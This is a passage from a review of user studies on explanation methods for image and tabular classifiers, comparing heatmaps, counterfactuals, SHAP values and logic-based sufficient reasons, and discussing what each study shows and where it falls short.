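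Showing people every set would overwhelm them, so the researchers designed a "structured attention graph". The graph starts with three sets of patches that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows smaller versions with one more patch removed at each level, along with the network's confidence in each version. It stops expanding a version once confidence is below 40%. Readers can therefore see that removing a bird's head, for example, lowers confidence a lot in one combination of patches and hardly at all in another.

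Sixty engineering students took part in the main study, in three groups. One group used the graphs, and the other two used heatmaps from either Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients and activations, or I-GOS, which searches for the important area by optimisation. Students saw two copies of each of ten photographs, with different parts hidden, and chose the copy the network was more likely to give the original label. They answered first without an explanation and then with one.

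Students got an average of 8.6 of the ten questions right with the graphs, 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, when guessing would give 5. Students with the graphs were also more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, while those with heatmaps were about equally confident in both. But the graphs took longer to read, so they were clearer than the heatmaps by the standard of forward simulation and less clear by the standard of speed.

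The task suited the graphs. Students had to predict what would happen when parts of a photograph were hidden, and the graphs gave the network's confidence for many photographs with parts hidden, while heatmaps contain no comparable figures. The graphs didn't include the exact combinations in the questions, but students could click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. The result is still fair, since someone may well want to know what happens when part of an image is missing, but we can't assume the graphs would do as well on other questions.

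A follow-up with 40 more students tested which parts of the display mattered. One group saw the full graph but couldn't click on it, while the other could click but saw only the three sets at the top. Both groups scored significantly lower than students who could click on the full graph. Students who saw the full graph without clicking still scored significantly higher than those who saw either heatmap. The researchers don't report how the three sets alone compared with the heatmaps, although students read the three sets faster than the full graph.

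The three sets alone are the closest thing in the study to a solver's output, because they are minimal and each is in some sense enough for the label. However, Shitole and colleagues checked each set with one fixed filling, black in the main experiments and a blurred copy of the photograph in a separate comparison, so the label might change if the hidden patches showed something else. The sets also consist of large square patches, so a person can often recognise what is in them, whereas a solver that works on single pixels need not select neighbouring ones.

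Since the sets did worse without the rest of the graph, part of the benefit must have come from seeing how the network's confidence falls as patches disappear. A sufficient reason doesn't contain this information, and SHAP values contain only some of it, as an average over many combinations. The study did not include SHAP, and we can't infer from the poor results for the other two heatmaps how SHAP's positive and negative colours would have done.

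### Finding out what a classifier relies on

Explanations are also meant to reveal when a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, tested this with computer-drawn pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Both consist of eight blocks, and the position of the legs tells them apart. The researchers also made the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks vary with the species, so that a network could learn to use them. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the species.

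The researchers could measure what their network had learned by redrawing a picture with one attribute changed. Changing the legs flipped the network's answer in 41.7% of cases, changing the colour in 7.1%, the shape in 3.9% and the background in 2.6%.

The main study had 240 participants, recruited online. All had an academic degree, and each had to watch three tutorial videos and pass comprehension tests. The researchers divided them equally among three displays:

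- a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy"
- generated counterfactual images, arranged in rows in which one animal gradually changes as the network's score moves from one species towards the other
- concepts, which are patterns that a program found inside the network, shown as example pictures with the matching areas highlighted

Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. The researchers removed 48 people whose written answers showed serious misunderstandings or copied text, which left 192. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly:

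| Attribute | Correct answer | Plain grid | Generated counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between the generated counterfactuals and the plain grid wasn't statistically significant. The counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour but made them worse at judging the background. The generator had also changed the background very slightly. Twenty-one people noticed this, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

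A logic-based counterfactual should be less likely to cause this mistake, because every pixel in it is necessary for the change of label. However, it shows only where the image has to change, so it would convey a change of colour less clearly than the rows of generated images, in which an animal turns from blue to red.

People who saw the concepts did much worse than the 50% they could have achieved by guessing, so the highlighting misled them. Their written answers help to explain why. Some saw that the whole animal was highlighted and couldn't tell whether this was because of its colour, shape or rotation. Others expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every picture, and decided that the legs were irrelevant when this didn't happen.

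Sufficient reasons and SHAP heatmaps could both cause the same confusion. If either highlights pixels on the animal's legs, a viewer still has to guess whether the network uses the legs' position or their colour. Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures partly to expose this weakness in heatmaps, but didn't include any heatmap method in the study.

The answers that the study counts as correct also fit the logic-based definitions poorly. The researchers reasonably called the background irrelevant because it pushed the network's score in no consistent direction. But changing the background flipped the network's answer for 2.6% of the pictures. For each of those pictures, the background must contain a logic-based counterfactual, so some of its pixels are relevant by definition. A solver that explained one of those pictures correctly could therefore lead a participant to give an answer about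 the network as a whole that the study counts as wrong.

### Recognising an object from part of a photograph

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and three versions of SHAP with people. The SHAP versions, MorphoSHAP (their own), ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP, divide up the image differently. Each of the 43 participants (42 according to another part of the paper) looked at 20 photographs.

For each photograph, participants first saw one heatmap and a copy of the photograph in which only the most important area was visible. They identified the object by choosing from four classes or "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method. They then saw the whole photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and chose the one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

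| Method | Objects identified correctly | Share of choices as best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not reported |

Grad-CAM helped people identify the most objects, but it was the least popular of the three methods whose share of votes was reported. Those three shares add up to almost exactly 100%, so it isn't clear what happened to any votes for PartitionSHAP. The instructions may have lowered Grad-CAM's share, because they told people to avoid heatmaps that highlighted too broad an area, and Grad-CAM tends to produce large, blurry patches.

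Prabhakaran and colleagues say that MorphoSHAP also put the least mental load on people, with a median time of 6.78 seconds per image, but their statistical test found no significant difference in time between the methods. Their test for accuracy found a significant difference somewhere among the four. They take this as evidence that MorphoSHAP improves people's accuracy, even though Grad-CAM scored higher.

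The paper describes the identification task as forward simulation, but participants had to name the object rather than predict the network's output. These tasks differ whenever a network relies on something other than the object. If it recognised a boat mainly from the water, an accurate explanation would show the water and hide the boat, and people would do badly on the task. The study therefore measured how well each method reveals a part of the object that people recognise.

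We could show a sufficient reason in the same way, by blanking out all the other pixels. It would probably do badly, because its pixels may not form a recognisable part of anything. The explanation would still be correct, because the pixels have to be enough for the classifier, not for a person.

The results still help in judging the claim about ASTERYX. Boumazouza and colleagues judged the clarity of heatmaps by comparing them side by side, much as participants did in the preference task. That task ranked the methods differently from the identification task, so a side-by-side judgement doesn't reliably show which picture is easier to use. The three versions of SHAP also scored quite differently, with MorphoSHAP and PartitionSHAP eight percentage points apart on identification. A finding that a logic-based picture is clearer than "SHAP" would therefore depend heavily on which version of SHAP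 it was compared with.

### How people would change an image themselves

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to make the counterfactuals themselves. They gave 42 computer science students 50 MNIST digits that a network had misclassified, along with the network's label and the correct one. The students could draw or erase pixels to help the network label each digit correctly. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest changes they could. In a pilot study, five people did the same task with 30 misclassified doodles.

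The researchers averaged the students' edited versions of each digit and compared the result with counterfactual images from four programs. Three of the programs, which are designed to keep changes small, changed the digits significantly less than the students did. The fourth, Revise, which uses an image generator, changed them more than the students on one measure of distance and about as much on the other. Averaging can only bring the students' versions closer to the original, so the typical student must have changed the digit at least as much as the averaged image shows.

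The students also produced clearer examples of the correct digit. The network's average confidence in the new label was 0.94 for their versions and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the programs' versions. When the network misclassified a doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while Revise produced nothing and the other programs made changes too faint to see. Even the students told to change as little as possible made larger edits than the programs designed for small changes.

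Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that look like typical members of the other class. This may be true, but the students were drawing, not choosing between explanations, and they didn't know exactly how the network classified images. Someone who wants a network to classify a drawing as a 5, and isn't sure what it takes, will sensibly draw a very obvious 5. The same person might find a smaller change more informative if a program worked it out for them.

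If the conclusion is right, it counts against logic-based counterfactuals, which by definition contain no unnecessary pixels. Ignatiev and colleagues found that changing a single edge pixel could flip the label of some digits, and no student would have drawn such a change. But a solver can turn a black pixel fully white, so its changes are at least visible. Boumazouza and colleagues show a counterfactual with the outline of an 8, which looks more like the students' drawings than the programs' faint changes do.

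Delaney and colleagues also review earlier tests. They cite a survey in which only about 7% of papers on counterfactual explanations compared rival methods in user tests, and most of those tests used tables of data. They discuss three studies with images in detail and think none of them settles much about counterfactuals.

A study by Goyal and colleagues tested something quite close to a logic-based counterfactual. Their method highlights the regions of a photograph that separate one class from another, such as the beak when comparing two species of seabird. People's accuracy was 77.8% with these highlights, 74.3% with highlights that didn't involve a comparison, and 71.1% with no explanation. The order favours counterfactuals, but there were only 26 participants and the differences weren't statistically significant.

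Cai and colleagues had 1,150 participants draw everyday objects for a classifier to recognise. The system then explained its answer with other people's drawings, either of the same object or of similar-looking objects from other classes. Drawings of the same object improved people's understanding when the classifier had made a mistake, but drawings from other classes, which served as counterfactuals, did not. Delaney and colleagues suggest that seeing drawings from as many as three other classes at once may have confused people.

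Akula and colleagues reported much larger benefits for their counterfactual method, CoCoX, which did better than several alternatives, including LIME. But they split 20 experts into ten groups, so each method was judged by two experts who answered five questions each, and ten answers are far too few to rank explanation methods. The result from the 60 non-experts is slightly firmer, with six people in each group.

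### Naming a digit with a network's advice

The study closest to ASTERYX's own images has a title that makes it sound more relevant than it is. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions*, asked 659 people to identify MNIST digits, including some with missing strokes and some that could be either a 4 or a 9. Participants saw the digit and a network's prediction, which was sometimes wrong. They also saw one of three styles of explanation, or none:

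- "Inductive" explanations showed similar digits as examples.
- "Deductive" explanations listed features of the digit and how they led to the prediction.
- "Abductive" explanations highlighted parts of the digit.

In the study by Cau and colleagues, "abductive" describes reasoning done by the person, who works out which of the highlighted areas best account for the prediction. In the logic-based method, the solver does the reasoning and returns a sufficient reason, a set of pixels it has proved are enough for the prediction. Both uses come from the idea of reasoning back from an observation to its cause. The highlighting in the study indicates how much weight the network gave to different areas, with no guarantee that those areas are enough for the prediction, so it is more like a SHAP heatmap.

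People based their decisions mainly on the digit itself and were usually too confident in them. Examples of similar digits were the most persuasive explanations, and they led people to follow the network's advice even when it was wrong. The effects of highlighting depended on how uncertain the network was.

This is a good reason not to treat confidence or agreement as signs of a clear explanation. The examples may well have seemed clear, but they made the network's mistakes harder to notice. Cau and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which heatmaps helped people learn which features of an image a system was sensitive to, but didn't help them predict its output for new images. That fits with Shitole and colleagues' finding that scores for Grad-CAM and I-GOS were close to guessing.

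MNIST may also be a poor dataset for testing whether an explanation is easy to use, because most people can read a handwritten digit without one. They might need an explanation to find out why a network misread a digit or how it would classify another, but this study used a different task.

### Scattered pixels and learned parts

None of these studies tested the kind of picture a solver typically produces for a digit, with a hundred or more separate pixels that may be scattered across the image. People may find such a picture hard to read because a single pixel means very little by itself. Some pixels are in the set because they are blank, and viewers can easily overlook why a blank pixel matters. The set also depends on the order in which the program tests the pixels, so part of the pattern may reflect that order.

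Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) work on logic-based explanations, but they accept much of this criticism in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. They argue that pixels are the wrong level for a human reader, and that explanations should use larger parts that the network has learned to recognise. They apply this idea to ProtoPNet, a type of network that stores features from training images, called "prototypes". The network measures how strongly each prototype appears in a new image and uses these similarities to score each class.

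ProtoPNet already explains its predictions by showing the prototypes with the highest similarities. Soria and colleagues show why this can mislead people, using an invented network that distinguishes royal penguins from emperor penguins:

| Prototype | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
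| Black back and white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

For image 1, multiplying the similarities by the weights gives "emperor" a score of 47 and "royal" a score of 115, so the network classifies it as "royal". An explanation limited to the top prototype would be that the image contains a royal's beak. Image 2 has the same top prototype with the same similarity, but its scores are 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network classifies it as "emperor". The same explanation fits both images, so the beak isn't enough to determine the label.

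Soria and colleagues add prototypes, from the highest similarity down, until the label is certain. Two are enough here. Suppose we know that the royal's beak has a similarity of 8, the emperor's neck patch has a similarity of 3, and no other prototype is above 3. The worst case for "royal" is then 3 for the emperor's beak, 3 for the back and belly, and 0 for the crest. "Emperor" would score 81 and "royal" 95, so the label must still be "royal".

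Two parts are much easier to take in than a hundred pixels, but a reader who expected a list of reasons in favour of "royal" would still misunderstand this explanation. The neck patch is evidence for an emperor penguin. It belongs in the explanation of "royal" because its low similarity limits how strong the remaining evidence can be.

Real explanations can be far longer. Soria and colleagues also have a method that uses the distances between prototypes. Its explanations are sets of pairs, each linking one area of the image to one prototype. They averaged about six pairs for MNIST digits and nine for CIFAR-10. For photographs of 200 species of bird, they averaged 671 pairs when the network was right. When it was wrong, they included all 98,000 possible pairs, so a reader couldn't learn from them which parts mattered.

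The researchers call explanations of this size "arguably not human-interpretable". They present this as a finding about the networks, which need very many parts before anything can be guaranteed. They still think learned parts suit people better than pixels do. This seems plausible for digits, where six pairs replace a long list of pixels, but they didn't test it with people.

The penguin example also makes the parts look more readable than they are. The researchers added names such as "royal's beak" themselves to make the example easier to follow, and they acknowledge that real prototypes have no direct link to human concepts. A user would see a patch of a training photograph and have to work out whether the network was responding to its colour, shape or texture. People couldn't do this with the highlighted concepts for Peeky and Stretchy.

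## What studies outside images add about SHAP and counterfactuals

Researchers have compared SHAP-style scores with counterfactuals more directly on tables of data, especially loan applications. Loan applications have named features, such as "income", that the applicant can sometimes change. A pixel has only a position and a colour, so people may find a method easy to use on loan applications but get nothing from it on images of digits. The evidence is limited even for tables. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley-based explanations that covers 3,735 interactions between people and AI, argues that researchers often assume explanations are useful in practice without showing it.

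### SHAP, rules and counterfactuals in one study

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications with eleven features each. One group had no help, and another saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation:

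- a bar chart of SHAP values
- a rule from Anchors, which lists conditions that give the prediction with at least 95% precision
- three counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, which are altered versions of the application that get the opposite prediction
- the three most similar applications in the training data

The Anchors rule is the closest of these to a sufficient reason. The DiCE counterfactuals include the new values, so they resemble witnesses more than sets of positions.

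Participants practised on eight applications and then judged eight more, of which the forest had got five right. Cau and Spano expected SHAP to help most, but no explanation improved accuracy significantly at their threshold of *p* = 0.01, which was strict because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals came closest (*p* = 0.0149), followed by SHAP (*p* = 0.0349). In their abstract, Cau and Spano say counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

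Participants also rated the counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than the SHAP charts, even though the counterfactuals came slightly closer to improving their decisions. The coefficients in a follow-up analysis suggest that counterfactuals mainly helped people reject the forest's wrong predictions and made almost no difference when it was right.

Participants judged loans rather than predicting what the forest would do, so someone with sensible ideas about credit could do well without understanding the forest. For images, the result is most relevant to counterfactuals that come with their witness, since these participants saw the new values.

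### Predicting what a model will do

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used forward simulation, which tests whether explanations help people predict a model's output. LIME improved their predictions on tabular data (*p* = 0.014). Anchors had no significant effect (*p* = 0.234), but the whole study included only 39 user tests, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the people with a program that learned to make the predictions. After learning from 16 examples, the program was right 94.5% of the time using SHAP values and 89.2% using Anchors. With 1,000 examples, it was right 99.3% and 93.7% of the time. SHAP has an advantage in this test because its values and the starting score add up to the model's output, so a program can learn to add them without learning what the features do. A person might be able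 to do this roughly by eye with five bars, but not with 784 shades of red and blue.

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) used a neural network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes based on five features, including the crime rate. In a trial run, people relied on what they thought the features' names meant instead of reading the explanations, so the researchers relabelled the features F1 to F5. This made the features more like pixels, which have no descriptive names.

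The participants were 46 people with experience in data science; 22 used SHAP and 24 used LIME. They studied explanations for three low-priced homes and then answered questions about how each feature affected the network's decision on two others. The network was confident about the first but less so about the second, which was closer to the boundary between two price classes. The average score with SHAP fell from 8.18 for the first home to 5.55 for the second. With LIME it went from 5.42 to 6.00, which wasn't a significant change.

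Practice should have raised the second score, which makes the drop more convincing. But the study used only one home of each kind, so something else about the second home may have made its SHAP plot harder to read. If the effect is real, it matters for images too, because people probably want an explanation most when the classifier is unsure, as with a digit that could be a 4 or a 9.

People's sense of difficulty poorly matched how well they answered. The researchers asked 20 participants which home had been harder, and 15 chose the first. None of those 15 had answered the questions about the second home correctly.

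Jalali and colleagues also report that counterfactuals improved people's understanding. They use "counterfactuals" to mean additional homes near the boundary, shown with their explanations, rather than the smallest changes that would flip a prediction. After seeing these and some homes that the network had misclassified, participants predicted the network's output correctly in 23 of 44 cases with SHAP, up from 15, and in 31 of 48 with LIME, up from 20. However, they had already answered the same questions about the same homes, and no group repeated the task without the extra material, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement. At most, the result supports showing people borderline cases, which would be easy to do with images.

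Each SHAP plot also had its own scale, so some bars were long even when every value was small. Participants mistook these bars for strong effects. Heatmaps have the same problem when each image has its own colour scale.

Feature names can also help people. Cau and Spano cite a study by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending, in which feature scores met more of the requirements for a good explanation when people knew something about the subject. People don't have that kind of knowledge about individual pixels.

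### Reading too much into an explanation

An explanation can be easy to read and still leave people with false beliefs. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations of models that predicted health risks. After each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of them.

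For the statement that people could judge from the explanation, 68% answered correctly with a bar chart of feature importance and 53% with a counterfactual written as a sentence. People also rated the counterfactual as harder to understand. For the other statement, the correct answer was always "cannot infer". People did significantly better on this one with counterfactuals than with the bar chart, but only 39% were right, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

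One of these statements was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. People couldn't judge this from the bar chart, which showed only how much the model relied on each feature overall. Among people shown the bar chart, those who wrongly thought they could judge such a statement were more confident than those who realised they couldn't.

The bars showed importance for the whole model, so this wasn't a test of SHAP values for a single prediction. But people may make a similar mistake with a SHAP heatmap, by assuming that brightening a red pixel would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that SHAP values can't guarantee this kind of conclusion.

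Counterfactuals carry a different risk, which is that people may take the features in one to be the most important. Xuan and colleagues tested whether people do this. With images, someone who sees one set of highlighted pixels could easily assume those pixels matter most, although the image may have thousands of other counterfactuals.

### How much detail people want

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, asked 280 people to rate explanations of credit decisions. Each person saw one of three forms:

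- **Plain:** because of these features, the prediction is P.
- **Counterfactual:** if these features had been different, the prediction would have changed from P to Q.
- **Complex counterfactual:** a longer version with an added "even if" clause.

Participants rated how accurate they thought the prediction was, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. About 75% found the counterfactuals understandable, compared with about 70% for each of the other forms. More than half thought the complex counterfactuals had enough detail, against about 40% for the other two.

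The plain explanations used the top features from LIME but left out the scores, so this isn't really a comparison with SHAP. Their wording is closer to that of a sufficient reason, though nothing guaranteed that the listed features were enough for the prediction. Participants also didn't have to use the explanations for anything, so the ratings don't show whether people understood the explanations correctly.

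Participants rated counterfactuals the clearest here, but in the studies by Cau and Spano and by Xuan and colleagues, they rated them less clear than the alternatives. This may be because the competing explanation in those two studies was a bar chart, while here it was another sentence.

People found explanations with one feature less understandable than those with two or three. In a separate study, *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) found that people generally preferred explanations with six features to those with three. Both results count against Ignatiev and colleagues' suggestion that smaller explanations are easier to interpret. But they concern only a few named features, so they give no reason to think that people would want an explanation made up of a hundred pixels.

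### Explanations that cover many cases

A sufficient reason covers every image that matches it, whereas most counterfactuals in these studies describe a single alternative. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested whether covering more cases helps. They showed 252 people loan applications that had been rejected, each with four features. Half of the explanations gave one value for each feature, such as an income of $854. The others gave a range for each feature, such as an income between $412 and $1,013. The program that computed the ranges guaranteed approval for any application within all four.

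Participants then had to identify changes that would lead to approval, predict the decision on new applications, and say which feature of an approved application could most easily tip it back into rejection. The average scores were:

| Measure | Points | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| People's rating of their own understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions made with high confidence, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

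The format, whether a table, a sentence or a set of number lines, made no significant difference to understanding, although people were faster with number lines than with sentences. Many people who were shown single points assumed that an application close to the point would be approved, which wasn't always true.

In this study, people who felt they understood more tended to get more answers right. Their impressions therefore reflected their actual understanding better than those of participants in Jalali and colleagues' study, perhaps because a region makes it easy to check whether an application fits.

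The result is encouraging for sufficient reasons, which also come with a guarantee about many inputs. But the questions suited the regions, because people could answer many of them by checking whether a value fell inside a range, which is easy with four features. With a digit, someone would have to compare a hundred or more pixels in two images to check whether the guarantee applied. A real person could also submit any application in a region, whereas most of the images that a sufficient reason covers are unrealistic.

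The study supports using ranges of brightness in explanations of greyscale images, but it doesn't show whether regions would do better than SHAP, because none of the participants saw SHAP values.

### Changes a person can make

Ramon and colleagues found that people's preference for counterfactuals depended on whether a loan was granted or denied. They asked 216 people in one study and 960 in another to choose between two explanations on behalf of a fictional customer. One was always a counterfactual, and the other ranked the features by their contribution to the decision. People clearly preferred the rankings when the loan was granted, but showed no significant preference when it was denied.

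This makes sense for loans, because someone who is refused one wants to know what to change. For images, the closest equivalent is probably a wrong label. A person whose handwritten 5 was read as a 6 may want to know what would fix it, but there is nothing to fix when a cat is labelled correctly.

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked nine legal experts about explanations of a refused loan and interviewed six of them. Some found the SHAP plots confusing, and one suggested that plain text would be easier for an average customer. The experts disagreed about whether DiCE counterfactuals were easier to understand. One thought they would be "great to make a customer happy" because they show how to improve an application, but found them no help in assessing the risk of discrimination.

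The experts also saw LORE, which gives one rule for the actual decision and another for the opposite decision. Of the explanations in these studies, it is the closest to a sufficient reason paired with a counterfactual. Only four experts assessed it, and their opinions ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the other explanations.

Counterfactuals are less useful when people can't change anything. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared them with causal explanations for smart homes in a study with 17 participants. In a scene where the resident couldn't change any of the relevant conditions, the two explanations had the same content in different words.

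The pixels named in a logic-based counterfactual for an image can always be changed on a computer, but often not by the person asking for the explanation. If the highlighted pixels formed a stroke, someone might add it to a handwritten digit. A counterfactual made up of a few grey pixels near the edge would be much less useful to them.
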